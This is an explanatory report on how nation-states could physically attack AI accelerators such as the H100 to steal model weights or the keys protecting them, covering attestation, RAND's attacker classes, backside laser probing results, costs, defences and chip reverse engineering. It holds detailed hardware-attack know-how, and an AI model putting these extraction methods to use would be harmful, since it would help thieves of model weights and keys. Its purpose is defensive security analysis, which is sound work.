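# Physical attacks by nation-states on AI accelerators, and the enclosures built against them

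## Where model weights sit in an accelerator, and who would attack it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly the multiplication of very large matrices. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Companies therefore encrypt the weights of their best models and restrict who may use them. A physical attacker bypasses these precautions by getting hold of the hardware, or getting close to it, and extracting the weights or the keys that protect them from the chips, the wiring or the signals that both give off. Defences against such attacks are older than AI, as banks and armed forces have long kept keys in sealed devices that erase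 their contents when someone opens them, inside buildings that few people may enter.

Stealing a model's weights lets an attacker skip training, which is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A later RAND report on the know-how behind AI models said that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability".

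### From storage to the compute cores

An accelerator can only compute on plaintext, or unencrypted data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that matrix multiplication needs the actual value of every weight. It adds that homomorphic encryption, a mathematical technique for computing on encrypted numbers, was not mature enough to run large models at the necessary speed. The weights must therefore be decrypted somewhere between the disk and the arithmetic, and where that happens determines what a physical attacker can hope to reach.

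The weights start out as an encrypted file on storage servers. The file is unreadable without the key, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for it than for the machines that use it. To start the model, an ordinary server, called the host, fetches the file over the data centre's network. In some designs, the host passes the encrypted file to the accelerator, and only the accelerator decrypts it. In others, the host's processor (the CPU) decrypts the weights inside a protected area, encrypts them again under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across. This means the weights also exist as plaintext inside the CPU.

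Data bound for NVIDIA's H100 pass through host memory first. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that software in a protected virtual machine on the CPU encrypts the data and puts them in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of host memory that both sides can access. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts them. The later B200 still has such a buffer, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The data travel over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its plug-in devices. When the H100's confidential mode is on, hardware at the edge of the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves, using a 256-bit key and a counter that makes identical messages look different when encrypted. When the mode is off, that hardware is inactive, and whatever the host has decrypted crosses the link in plaintext.

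Inside the accelerator, the decrypted weights go into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. They stay there in plaintext for as long as the model serves users. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a language model must often reload its weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A cipher protecting HBM would have to keep up with some of the heaviest memory traffic in the machine. The weights then pass in slices, still in plaintext, through small memories on the processor and into the compute cores. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, identifies the cores and the accelerator's memory as the places where data are unencrypted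 during computation.

A dump of the HBM contains raw bytes, without the tables that record which part of the model sits at which address. An attacker who knows the AI software could probably reassemble the model anyway. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout, observes that common AI software places weights in large unbroken regions, leaves them there, and reads them in a predictable order.

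The last part of the path is the wiring between accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson describe fast links, such as NVLink within a rack and InfiniBand-type networks across racks, that carry parameter updates during training as well as intermediate results. Protection for these links varies by product, so an owner has to check each one. Nertney's paper describes encryption on all of the H100's paths in and out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis. Thiergart and colleagues count encrypted links among the features a high-security accelerator needs, and find that commercial products still lack some of the features on their list.

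### The package and the board

A data-centre accelerator has a flat package under its cooler. At the centre of the package is the processor die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The die usually lies face down, with its transistors towards the board and the plain back of the silicon towards the cooler. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so anyone who can remove what covers the back can reach the transistors with infrared light. The HBM stacks stand beside the die, and in many designs both rest on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the thousands of short wires between them. "Interposer" can also mean a small board that an attacker slips between a processor and its memory to record or alter the traffic.

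Putting memory in the package helps the defender. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that an attacker cannot tap its wires as he could those of an ordinary memory module on a circuit board, and that some GPU security designs therefore trust HBM as much as the die itself. This trust depends on how much effort an attack takes, since the wires are only a few millimetres further in and a laboratory can open a package.

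The die also stores the chip's permanent secrets in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets once and nobody can reset. A small security processor uses these secrets when the chip starts. The board around the package holds the voltage regulators that feed it, the clock supply, the connectors for PCIe and for links to other accelerators, and a debugging port. Power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary with the data a chip is handling, as Lee and colleagues explain, so the supply lines can leak information about that data. An attacker can also make a circuit compute a wrong result by briefly lowering the voltage or disturbing the clock.

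An attacker might also use the server's baseboard management controller, a second small computer with its own network connection that lets technicians restart, inspect and update the machine remotely. Nertney calls an attacker's access to it potentially catastrophic. In confidential mode, the H100 lets the controller read only basic facts about the card's health, and it disables the debugging port.

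### How a chip earns the key

Encrypting the weights only helps if the decryption key reaches a genuine chip running the right software. The first evidence of this comes from the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks the first code the chip runs. For each H100, NVIDIA burns a unique private identity key into the fuses, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. At start-up, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and blocks any firmware NVIDIA hasn't signed.

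NVIDIA builds a trusted execution environment (TEE) into its H100 GPU. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the machine's owner and operator. On a CPU, it shuts out even the operating system. On the H100, it covers the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with a barrier against requests from the host.

Attestation lets an outsider check all this remotely, using a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it runs. The checker, a person or program, sends a new random number each time so that nobody can pass off an old statement as current. The chip returns the number with measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs the whole with an attestation key that it derives anew at each full reset. The chip's permanent identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate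 for the identity key. The checker follows these certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has revoked none of them, and compares the fingerprints with reference values.

The release of the weights' key then follows, in the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in four steps:

1. A key management system, a service that holds keys and hands them out under fixed rules, stores the key that decrypts the weights.
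2. The program inside the TEE opens a secure connection to that service.
3. It sends an attestation statement that includes a newly made public key, whose private half never leaves the TEE.
4. The service checks the statement, encrypts the weights' key with the public key, and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can unwrap it.

All of this depends on the secret in the chip's fuses. An attacker who extracted one chip's identity key could sign statements on behalf of a machine he controls, with measurements of his choosing, and a key service that accepts any genuine chip would release the key to the weights. The owner can make this harder by admitting only listed chips, and the manufacturer can revoke a certificate if somebody notices the theft. NVIDIA says the H100's confidential mode is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. That helps explain why a tamper-proof hardware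 module for weights was ranked separately from confidential computing in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for which Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and the module came eighth.

### One terabyte and 32 bytes

The largest AI models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The 8-bit number formats now spreading through AI data centres allow each parameter to be stored in one byte, so the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes). By comparison, a 256-bit key fills 32 bytes.

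10¹² bytes ÷ 32 bytes ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰

The weights are about 30 billion times the size of the key. An attack that recovers one bit per second would yield the key in a little over four minutes, but would take about 250,000 years to recover the weights, at 8 × 10¹² bits. To copy the weights in a month, the attacker would need to read about three million bits per second continuously. A tap on a fast link that carries plaintext can easily reach that rate, but methods that read a few circuit elements at a time, or average thousands of noisy measurements to determine one bit, are too slow.

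Lee and colleagues reach a similar view on engineering grounds. They judge it practically difficult to recover all the weights from outside measurements. An accelerator runs many multiplications at once, so a measurement picks up a mixture of them, and there is far more secret data to recover than in a cipher chip. They also note that many published attacks recover only the model's architecture.

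Errors are slightly less of a problem for someone stealing weights than for someone stealing a key. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) cites experiments in which models kept working after bits in their stored weights had flipped, so a thief can still use a flawed copy. A key has to be exact, but an attacker who knows which bits are doubtful can correct it with little extra work. Twenty uncertain bits leave about a million candidates, which a computer can try quickly.

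An attacker who has the key still needs the encrypted we 

ights file. That file passes through storage, network and host, all of which the design treats as untrusted, and a state able to reach the chip can probably reach them too. The defender's best remaining hope is the file's size. RAND argued in 2024 that terabyte-sized weights make copying easier to spot or block, and this applies equally to encrypted weights.

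A large model has to be spread across several packages. The HBM in one package holds on the order of a hundred gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs about ten packages, without counting the model's working data. Each added package and link is another thing the defender must guard. NVIDIA offers a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches between them as one unit. A thief who reads out all the memory in one package gets roughly a tenth of the model, but a single key may unlock the whole file if the owner encrypted it under one key, so slow attacks on a chip mainly target keys.

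### The attacker

Whether these attacks are a practical concern depends on the attacker. In 2024, RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, and defined a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that can withstand each class. Its later report on algorithmic know-how uses the same classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
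|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means and better access | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
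| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 operations can also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The budgets understate what a state can do, because it can reuse what it has already built. An intelligence service that already has a chip laboratory, for example, pays only the marginal cost of using it again.

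The definitions are more cautious at the higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about these levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence will not settle this disagreement soon, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier operations they knew of had never become public.

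The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, builds on the top row of the table. In the standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted for it, the adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models' economic value would come increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers. They argue that rival states would have strong reasons to acquire such models or to stop others from having them.

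In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, far below SL5. A year earlier, RAND had written that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) now says that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim has not yet been tested in a working facility.

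### Three kinds of access

The circumstances in which an attacker gets access to the hardware matter more than money or skill, because they determine how long the attacker has, whether the chip is running, and whether the attacker is free to damage it.

An attacker's earliest opportunity comes before delivery, when he can alter a chip during design or manufacture, or a board or server on its way to the customer. The owner then installs the altered part himself. Lee and colleagues warn that chip designs now include blocks from outside suppliers, that other firms do the manufacturing, and that a malicious circuit which rarely activates can pass the usual tests. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends identifying the key data-centre components that now come from China and moving their supply to more trusted places. The attacker can work slowly because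 the altered part stays in service for years. But he has to decide what to build before he knows exactly how the owner will use the machine, and he needs some way to get the data out.

A bribed technician or an intruder with covert access to a running machine has only minutes or hours. The weights are in HBM and the keys are active, but the machine must keep working, because a failure would draw attention. The attacker therefore can't open the package, but can attach or hide something at the connectors, the cables, the management controller or in the space around the board, and then leave. Ordinary maintenance provides cover. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people with tools and spare parts are a normal sight. The state where the data centre is located may not need cover. RAND cautions that organisations will find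 their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

An attacker who steals or buys a chip can work on it in a laboratory with all the time and equipment he wants. He can strip off the cooler, thin the silicon and ruin the part. He can also practice on other chips first. At a few tens of thousands of dollars apiece, a hundred would cost a few million dollars, well under one per cent of an OC5 budget. But the weights will be gone, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power fails. Ordinary memory chips retain data long enough for a quick thief to read them in another machine, but memory bonded into a package would be hard to move. The H100 also locks its memory after the reset that switches confidential mode on or off, until the firmware has wiped it. Any reset erases the session keys that protected the chip's traffic, but the identity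 key in the fuses remains after both resets and power loss.

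## Reading a chip with light through its back side

An attacker with a stolen accelerator in a laboratory can use infrared light for much of the search for its identity key. Chip makers developed these infrared methods for failure analysis, which is the work of finding faults in finished chips. Metal wiring covers the front of a modern die and hides the transistors, so engineers learned to view them from the back, through the silicon.

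### How a transistor shows its state

Silicon blocks visible light but lets near-infrared light through. It absorbs a photon only if the photon has the roughly 1.12 electronvolts needed to free an electron. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, so light above roughly 1.1 micrometres passes through. Security researchers mostly use light at 1.3 micrometres, where a photon has 0.95 electronvolts. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues photographed a chip's circuits through about 750 micrometres of silicon without grinding any of it away (*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, 2018).

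The beam passes through the silicon to the transistors and the metal behind them, which reflect part of it. *Trojan Awakener* (2021), a paper on finding malicious circuits by this method, explains that the concentration of free charge carriers in a transistor depends on its state, and that those carriers affect how silicon refracts and absorbs light. When a transistor switches, the reflected beam therefore becomes very slightly brighter or dimmer.

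In laser voltage probing, the operator holds the beam on one spot and records the reflected light over time, which gives the waveform of the electrical signal there. The signal changes the reflected light so little that the chip must repeat the same operation many times while the instrument averages the results. Laser voltage imaging sweeps the beam over an area and keeps only the part of the reflected signal that varies at a chosen frequency. Everything that switches at that frequency appears as a bright spot on a map. If the operator chooses the chip's clock frequency, the map shows the transistors that the clock drives.

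Neither technique can read a bit that sits in memory, because nothing about it is changing. Laser logic state imaging can. The operator stops the clock to keep every stored bit fixed, and makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. The ripple reaches the channels of the transistors that are on, which appear bright in the scan, while those that are off stay mostly dark. A typical memory cell has four main transistors, which form two inverters that each keep the other's output fixed. Two of the four are on at any time, and which two depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1, so the operator can read the bit from a single scan.

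Thermal laser stimulation uses the laser as a heater instead of measuring reflected light. Warming one side of a transistor produces a small voltage through the Seebeck effect, which thermocouples use to measure temperature. If the transistor is on, that voltage passes through it and slightly turns on another transistor in the memory cell, so the cell draws a little more current. The operator plots the chip's supply current against the position of the beam to get an image in which 0s and 1s look different. The supply line must have little electrical noise, so memory with its own power supply is the best target.

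In photon emission analysis, a cooled camera collects infrared photons that transistors occasionally emit when they switch. The camera views them through the back of the die, and no laser is needed. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) points out that one switching event is very unlikely to produce a photon, so the circuit has to repeat the same work many times. Transistors that are off can also emit faint light if they leak enough current, which in principle reveals stored bits, but only on some chips.

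### Getting from a package to a key

An attacker first needs a clear view of the silicon. This is trivial with many field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file, because the die lies face down in the package with its back bare. With other chips, the attacker has to remove the plastic and, if the die sits face up, remount the chip upside down on a new board.

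An accelerator's die lies face down too, but a cooler covers it, and the chip can give off hundreds of watts. An attacker who wants to watch it run has to take the cooler off and either remove the heat some other way or keep most of the chip idle. Neither is easy, though chip makers face the same problem when they debug their own products.

The attacker then has to find the right circuit, which usually takes longest. Memory shows up in an ordinary infrared photograph as a regular grid. Data sheets and design software may reveal the rough layout, and activity maps narrow the search further. The attacker can also load two different secrets in turn into a chip of his own, image the chip with each, and subtract one image from the other. Whatever remains depends on the secret. Once he knows where to look, reading the value may take only minutes.

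The attacker needs a laser scanning microscope of the kind used in failure-analysis laboratories. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) gives a price of around $1 million for a system that does both logic state imaging and thermal stimulation, and about $100,000 for thermal stimulation alone. It also reports that an attacker could rent a suitable machine, with an operator, for about $300 an hour. Renting one around the clock for a week would cost about $50,000, which the criminal groups in RAND's class OC3 could afford, let alone a state.

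The cheapest equipment for these attacks keeps getting cheaper. In 2024, Sam Beaumont and Larry Trowell of the security firm NetSPI presented RayV Lite, an open-source laser microscope for attacking chips that costs less than $500 to build. They intended it for both reading logic states and laser fault injection, which uses light to force errors. The low price matters more to hobbyists and small criminal groups than to intelligence services, which could always afford more expensive equipment. Cheap instruments also tend to scan slowly and drift, which is a problem when the target is small.

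*LaserEscape* (Khalaj Monfared, Mitard and colleagues, 2024) says that optical probing can succeed within days even if the attacker knows little about the chip.

### What researchers have read

In 2016, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues were the first to report a laser voltage probing attack on a security chip. They attacked an FPGA from the 60-nanometre (nm) process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name no longer refers to the size of a feature on the chip. The researchers had built the key circuit themselves, so sceptics could reasonably ask whether the method would work on a commercial product they hadn't designed.

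Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a 28 nm FPGA from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The chip's configuration file, or bitstream, often contains a company's valuable designs, so customers store it encrypted and the chip decrypts it while loading. The team read the decrypted data from the chip, so they didn't need the key. As Pretterhofer (2021) recounts in *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities*, the team located the configuration logic from its irregular appearance and its activity at the loading clock's frequency. They identified the decryption core because it was active only when the file was encrypted. By loading files with known patterns, they worked out which wires carried which bits, and then they read the wires one at a time. Recording the raw plaintext took 43 minutes. The whole project, including reverse engineering, took less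 than ten working days, and the chip needed no preparation.

The attack required loading the same file again and again. Xilinx's next generation, the 20 nm Ultrascale FPGAs, can defend against this by counting failed or repeated start-ups and erasing the key when the count gets too high. Customers could keep the key in a small battery-backed memory, which Xilinx considered safer than fuses because the chip can wipe it if it detects tampering.

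Lohrke and colleagues got around the chip's defences by switching it off. With only the battery supply connected, the key stayed in memory but none of the defences were running. The supply line was also quiet because nothing else was active, which thermal stimulation requires. The team took about seven hours to find the memory and work out which cell held which bit of the 256-bit key. After that, reading a key took less than 15 minutes, and their software got every bit right for all seven keys they tried. They estimated that, at rental prices, the attack would cost $2,100 to develop and $75 for each further key.

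Xilinx also let customers store the key encrypted under a secret that every chip in the family shares. An attacker would then read only the encrypted key, but he could load it into another chip of the same family, which would decrypt it and accept the stolen file. Likewise, encrypting a key that protects AI weights doesn't help much if any chip of the same type can decrypt it.

Another standard defence, called masking, works well against attackers who measure power consumption. Instead of handling a secret value directly, the circuit splits it into random shares, all of which are needed to recover it. In one example from the snapshot experiments by Krachenfels and colleagues, the shares of a key byte were A6, 28 and 39 in hexadecimal, which give the real byte, B7, when combined with bitwise exclusive-or. Designers can prove that a masked circuit is secure against anyone who observes fewer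 wires at a time than there are shares.

Logic state imaging observes every register at once, so the assumption behind the proof fails. Researchers tested this on a 60 nm FPGA running a masked version of AES, the most widely used cipher. They knew where the key registers were and stopped the clock to image them. They read all 384 bits of a three-share key in 65 minutes and all 640 bits of a five-share key in 108 minutes, without errors. Doubling the number of shares roughly doubles the work for an attacker using this method, whereas the work grows exponentially with the number of shares for an attacker measuring power.

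They then tried a two-share version without using the locations of the individual registers. They took snapshots at 12 consecutive clock steps, which required 24 hours of unattended scanning. A logic solver then searched for an assignment of bits to registers that was consistent with AES, and found the key in 1 hour and 47 minutes. Many assignments fit, because the two shares of a value are interchangeable, but they all give the same key. Renting the microscope would have cost about $7,200. The team had full control of the clock and knew the design of the cipher circuit, advantages that an attacker of a commercial chip may not have.

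*Automatic Extraction of Secrets*, by an overlapping group, describes an attack that needs even less expert work. The attacker loads hundreds of random keys into a chip he owns, takes an image for each, and trains a neural network to predict every key bit from the images. He doesn't need to know the layout or what a memory cell looks like. For the battery-backed memory of the 20 nm FPGA, 100 images were enough to locate all 256 bits. A microcontroller from the much older 180 nm node was harder. When the memory around the key held random data, the network needed roughly eight times as many images as when it held zeros, and collecting the full set of 821 images took about 178 hours.

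Krachenfels and colleagues tested their method on held-back images of the training chip and did not go on to read an unknown key from a second chip. The method also requires a chip that accepts keys of the attacker's choosing, which rules out a key that the manufacturer has burned into fuses. Training data would be easier to collect for the session keys that protect an accelerator's traffic, because someone who buys an H100 can run the host, take part in the key exchange, and so know which key the chip held in each image. But locating the session keys wouldn't give the attacker the identity key.

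Even so, fuses protect a key less than they seem to, because the key has to sit in ordinary registers, at least briefly, while the chip uses it. Krachenfels and colleagues note that some cipher circuits don't clear these registers when they finish, so the key stays there until the power goes off.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly found new ways to attack older chips. In *Leakback CRC* (2026), Seifert, Paar and colleagues exploited a reliability feature of AMD's 7-Series FPGAs, a 28 nm family. The chip regularly rereads its decrypted configuration to check for bits that radiation has flipped, so an attacker can repeat a measurement as often as needed without restarting the chip. The team reconstructed the complete circuit design this way, but couldn't recover data that changed while the chip was running, because the check skips it.

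In September 2026, AMD published a security bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, on a related attack by one of the same researchers, Antonio Saavedra. The attack recovers configuration data as it crosses an internal port of an Artix-7, also a 7-Series chip. AMD announced no fix in the bulletin. The company treats such access to the die as outside the threat model for these chips and suggests that customers at higher risk consider tamper-detecting enclosures. NVIDIA takes much the same position on sophisticated physical attacks against the H100.

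### How much detail the light can show

None of the chips above is a data-centre accelerator, and none was made on a process finer than 20 nm. The most recent attacks, from 2025 and 2026, used 28 nm chips. The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process, so whether the same methods would work on it depends on how fine a detail the microscope can resolve.

Two points of light blur into one if they are closer together than

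R = 0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. For a lens in air it can't exceed 1. A solid immersion lens touches the back of the die, so the light never passes through air on its way from the silicon to the lens. The limit then rises to silicon's refractive index, about 3.5. Lohrke and colleagues used an ordinary lens with an aperture of 0.71 and cite a solid immersion lens with 3.1. At 1.3 micrometres, these give

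0.61 × 1.3 / 0.71 ≈ 1.12 micrometres

0.61 × 1.3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.26 micrometres

The better lens could resolve details of 0.21 micrometres with light of 1.06 micrometres, which silicon absorbs only weakly. This is consistent with the resolution of about 0.2 micrometres that Krachenfels and colleagues give for the best infrared systems.

In a 5 nm-class process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 50 nm apart. NVIDIA puts 80 billion transistors on the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon, which leaves each about 0.01 square micrometres on average. A register bit needs around two dozen transistors, so it should take up roughly 0.24 square micrometres. If the spot is a circle with R as its diameter, the comparison comes out like this:

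| | Ordinary lens | Solid immersion lens |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the spot | 1.12 micrometres | 0.26 micrometres |
| Gate spacings across the spot | 22 | 5 |
| H100 transistors under the spot | About 96 | About 5 |
| H100 register bits under the spot | About 4 | About 0.2 |

Neither lens can pick out a single transistor, but an attacker can still read a bit if the blurred patch looks different for a 0 and a 1. On the 60 nm FPGA, the patch that revealed one register bit measured about 7 by 9 micrometres and contained many transistors besides the register's own. The researchers read the bit by comparing the patch with one reference image of a 0 and one of a 1, without working out what each of the other transistors did.

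The important measure is therefore how many separate spots fit onto one bit. On the 60 nm FPGA, about 64 spots fit onto each bit. The cells in the 20 nm FPGA's key memory measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, although Lohrke and colleagues had expected about 0.3 by 0.3. They suspect that the designers made the cells large for reliability and low leakage, so that the battery would last. About nine spots fit onto each of those cells. The microcontroller had the smallest cells read in these experiments, at 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres, and about five spots fit onto each.

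An H100 register bit under a solid immersion lens would also get about five spots. By this measure, reading an accelerator's register looks about as hard as reading the microcontroller's memory, which researchers managed. Under an ordinary lens, four register bits would blur together, and nobody in these experiments separated bits that were blurred like this. Krachenfels and colleagues suspected that neural networks could separate them but hadn't tried.

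Dense memory is harder to read this way. A standard memory cell in a 5 nm-class process covers only about 0.02 square micrometres, so two or three fit under even the smaller spot. Lohrke and colleagues expected thermal stimulation to need cells of roughly 2 micrometres with their own lens and about 0.47 micrometres with the best one available. They argued that the attack could still work at the 5 nm node if designers keep making battery-backed key cells about ten times as wide as normal ones. An accelerator may not have battery-backed key memory.

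The estimate for registers could also be too optimistic. Smaller transistors change the reflected light less, so each measurement takes longer. All the chips in these experiments have flat transistors. The H100's transistors are thin fins that stand up from the surface, and Lohrke and colleagues warned that fins might respond differently to heating. The H100's die is very large, and no public map shows where the keys are.

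The chip industry has to find faults in its newest products, so it pays for tools that can. Krachenfels and colleagues report that failure analysts had already used optical probing at the 10 nm node, and that visible light gives even finer detail because of its shorter wavelength. To use visible light, an attacker must thin the silicon to a few micrometres, because the light can't get through much more. A state could buy the same tools, so keys in a current accelerator may be vulnerable even though nobody has published the attack.

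The weights are much safer from state imaging than keys are. The fastest scan in these experiments captured the microcontroller's 8,192 bits of memory in 13 minutes, or about ten bits per second. That is fast enough to read a key but far too slow to read a terabyte of weights.

### Blocking the view

An opaque coating on the back of the die blocks the light, but an attacker can polish it off without the chip detecting the removal. Ordinary light sensors don't help either, because they are made of silicon, and the light used in these attacks passes through silicon without freeing electrons.

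A better coating is an active one, which interacts with circuits on the die so that the chip can detect when somebody has damaged or removed it. Krachenfels and colleagues thought this the most promising defence in 2021, partly because it would also hinder attacks with ion and electron beams, but they knew of no version ready for mass production. A serious weakness, which Lohrke and colleagues had already pointed out, is that the check needs power and so does nothing while the chip is off. Heat sensors that might detect the laser have the same weakness. They also have to run independently of the main clock, or an attacker could disable them by stopping it.

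Lohrke and colleagues built a defence for battery-backed memory that works with the main power off. A small circuit on the battery line draws a randomly varying current, which hides the tiny changes the laser causes. At a moderate noise level, they could no longer read all the bits, even with more laser power and five scans averaged together. With somewhat more noise, the memory disappeared from the image. They calculated that the battery would still last eleven years, but left out the power needed to generate the noise. The defence protects only against thermal stimulation, and an attacker with enough time could average many more than five scans.

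Logic state imaging depends on a rippling supply voltage, so a voltage regulator inside the chip could prevent it by keeping the secure circuits' supply constant. Krachenfels and colleagues caution that the regulator can let the ripple through if the attacker lowers the regulator's input voltage far enough.

Newer manufacturing processes may obstruct the view as a side effect. Intel's 18A process puts the wires that supply power on the back of the die, and TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's accelerators, has announced the same for its A16 process. Moving the power wires improves performance by leaving more room for signals on the front. But it also makes the silicon behind the transistors extremely thin and puts metal where light used to pass through. This would defeat most of the experiments above as the researchers carried them out.

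It is less clear how long power wiring on the back of a chip would hold up as a barrier. The wiring doesn't detect attacks, and light may get through the gaps. An attacker might also cut away some of the metal over the target circuit and leave enough to keep the chip running. Chip makers will want a way to see into these dies to find faults, and attackers may be able to use it too. The H100 and B200 have conventional power wiring, and data centres will be using them for years.

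Keys that exist only briefly are harder to catch. Krachenfels and colleagues needed more than two minutes to scan 16 register bits, so a key that a chip erases after a thousandth of a second is gone long before the beam reaches it. An attacker can get around this by freezing the chip while it holds the key, which also makes it harder for the chip to erase its keys. If the clock signal comes from outside the chip, the attacker can stop it. If the chip generates its own clock, he may be able to lower the supply voltage until the circuits stop working but the memory keeps its contents. Lohrke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this to a high-security smartcard, and *Chypnosis* (2025) combines lowered voltage with logic state imaging on a 28 nm FPGA.

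Changing keys often also doesn't protect encrypted weights that a thief has already copied, because he needs only the key that was in use when he copied them. The identity key can't be changed at all, because it is stored in the fuses.

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced the most ambitious product so far, tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which combine processors, programmable logic and AI engines. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a reprint of the press release, AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one, covering the entire surface. The sensor die detects physical attacks, and the chip won't start if somebody has disturbed or removed that die. AMD calls these the first chips of their type with built-in protection for the back side. It expects to deliver samples in the second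 half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

A cover that the chip needs in order to run improves on a coating, because an attacker can only watch the chip decrypt something while it is running. Customers who want this level of protection today usually have to design their own enclosures and security chips (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*).

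A chip that refuses to start can still hold its keys, though. Lohrke and colleagues read keys from a chip that was switched off. If an attacker could remove the sensor die without destroying what lies beneath it, a key in battery-backed memory would still be there to read, unless the chip had erased it first. Whether this attack would work depends on how the sensors behave on battery power and whether an alarm wipes the keys. Outsiders can't test either until AMD ships samples.

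The new Versal chips are also not data-centre accelerators. Their top speed is 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and sheds most of that heat through the back of the die, where a sensor die would have to go.

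## Cutting into the chip and forcing errors

An attacker who can't read a key with light can cut into the chip to reach its memory and wires, or leave the circuits intact and force them to make an error he can exploit. Cutting requires an expensive laboratory and ruins chips. The electronics for forcing an error can cost just a few tens of dollars, and in 2021 researchers used this method to extract attestation keys from AMD's server processors.

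### Taking a chip apart

Invasive work begins with opening the package. Acid dissolves plastic packages, and a milling machine removes the metal lid from some packages that hold several dies. The laboratory often cuts straight across one chip to learn each layer's thickness and material. It then strips further chips layer by layer, by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions, and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the images, identifies the transistors and wires, and produces a list of every logic gate and its connections. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes this sequence.

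The result is mainly a map of where a key sits, which wires carry it and which circuits protect it. The attacker can then target another chip of the same type with less guesswork.

The equipment costs millions of dollars, but an attacker can hire someone who already has it. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, reports that Chinese firms charge 30 cents per gate to map a chip, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip. At that price and four transistors per gate, mapping all of an H100 would cost $6 billion, six times the budget RAND gives for an OC5 operation. But an attacker who wants a key needs to map only the security processor and its surroundings. If those contain a million gates, mapping them would cost $300,000, and probably more because the H100 is made on such a fine process.

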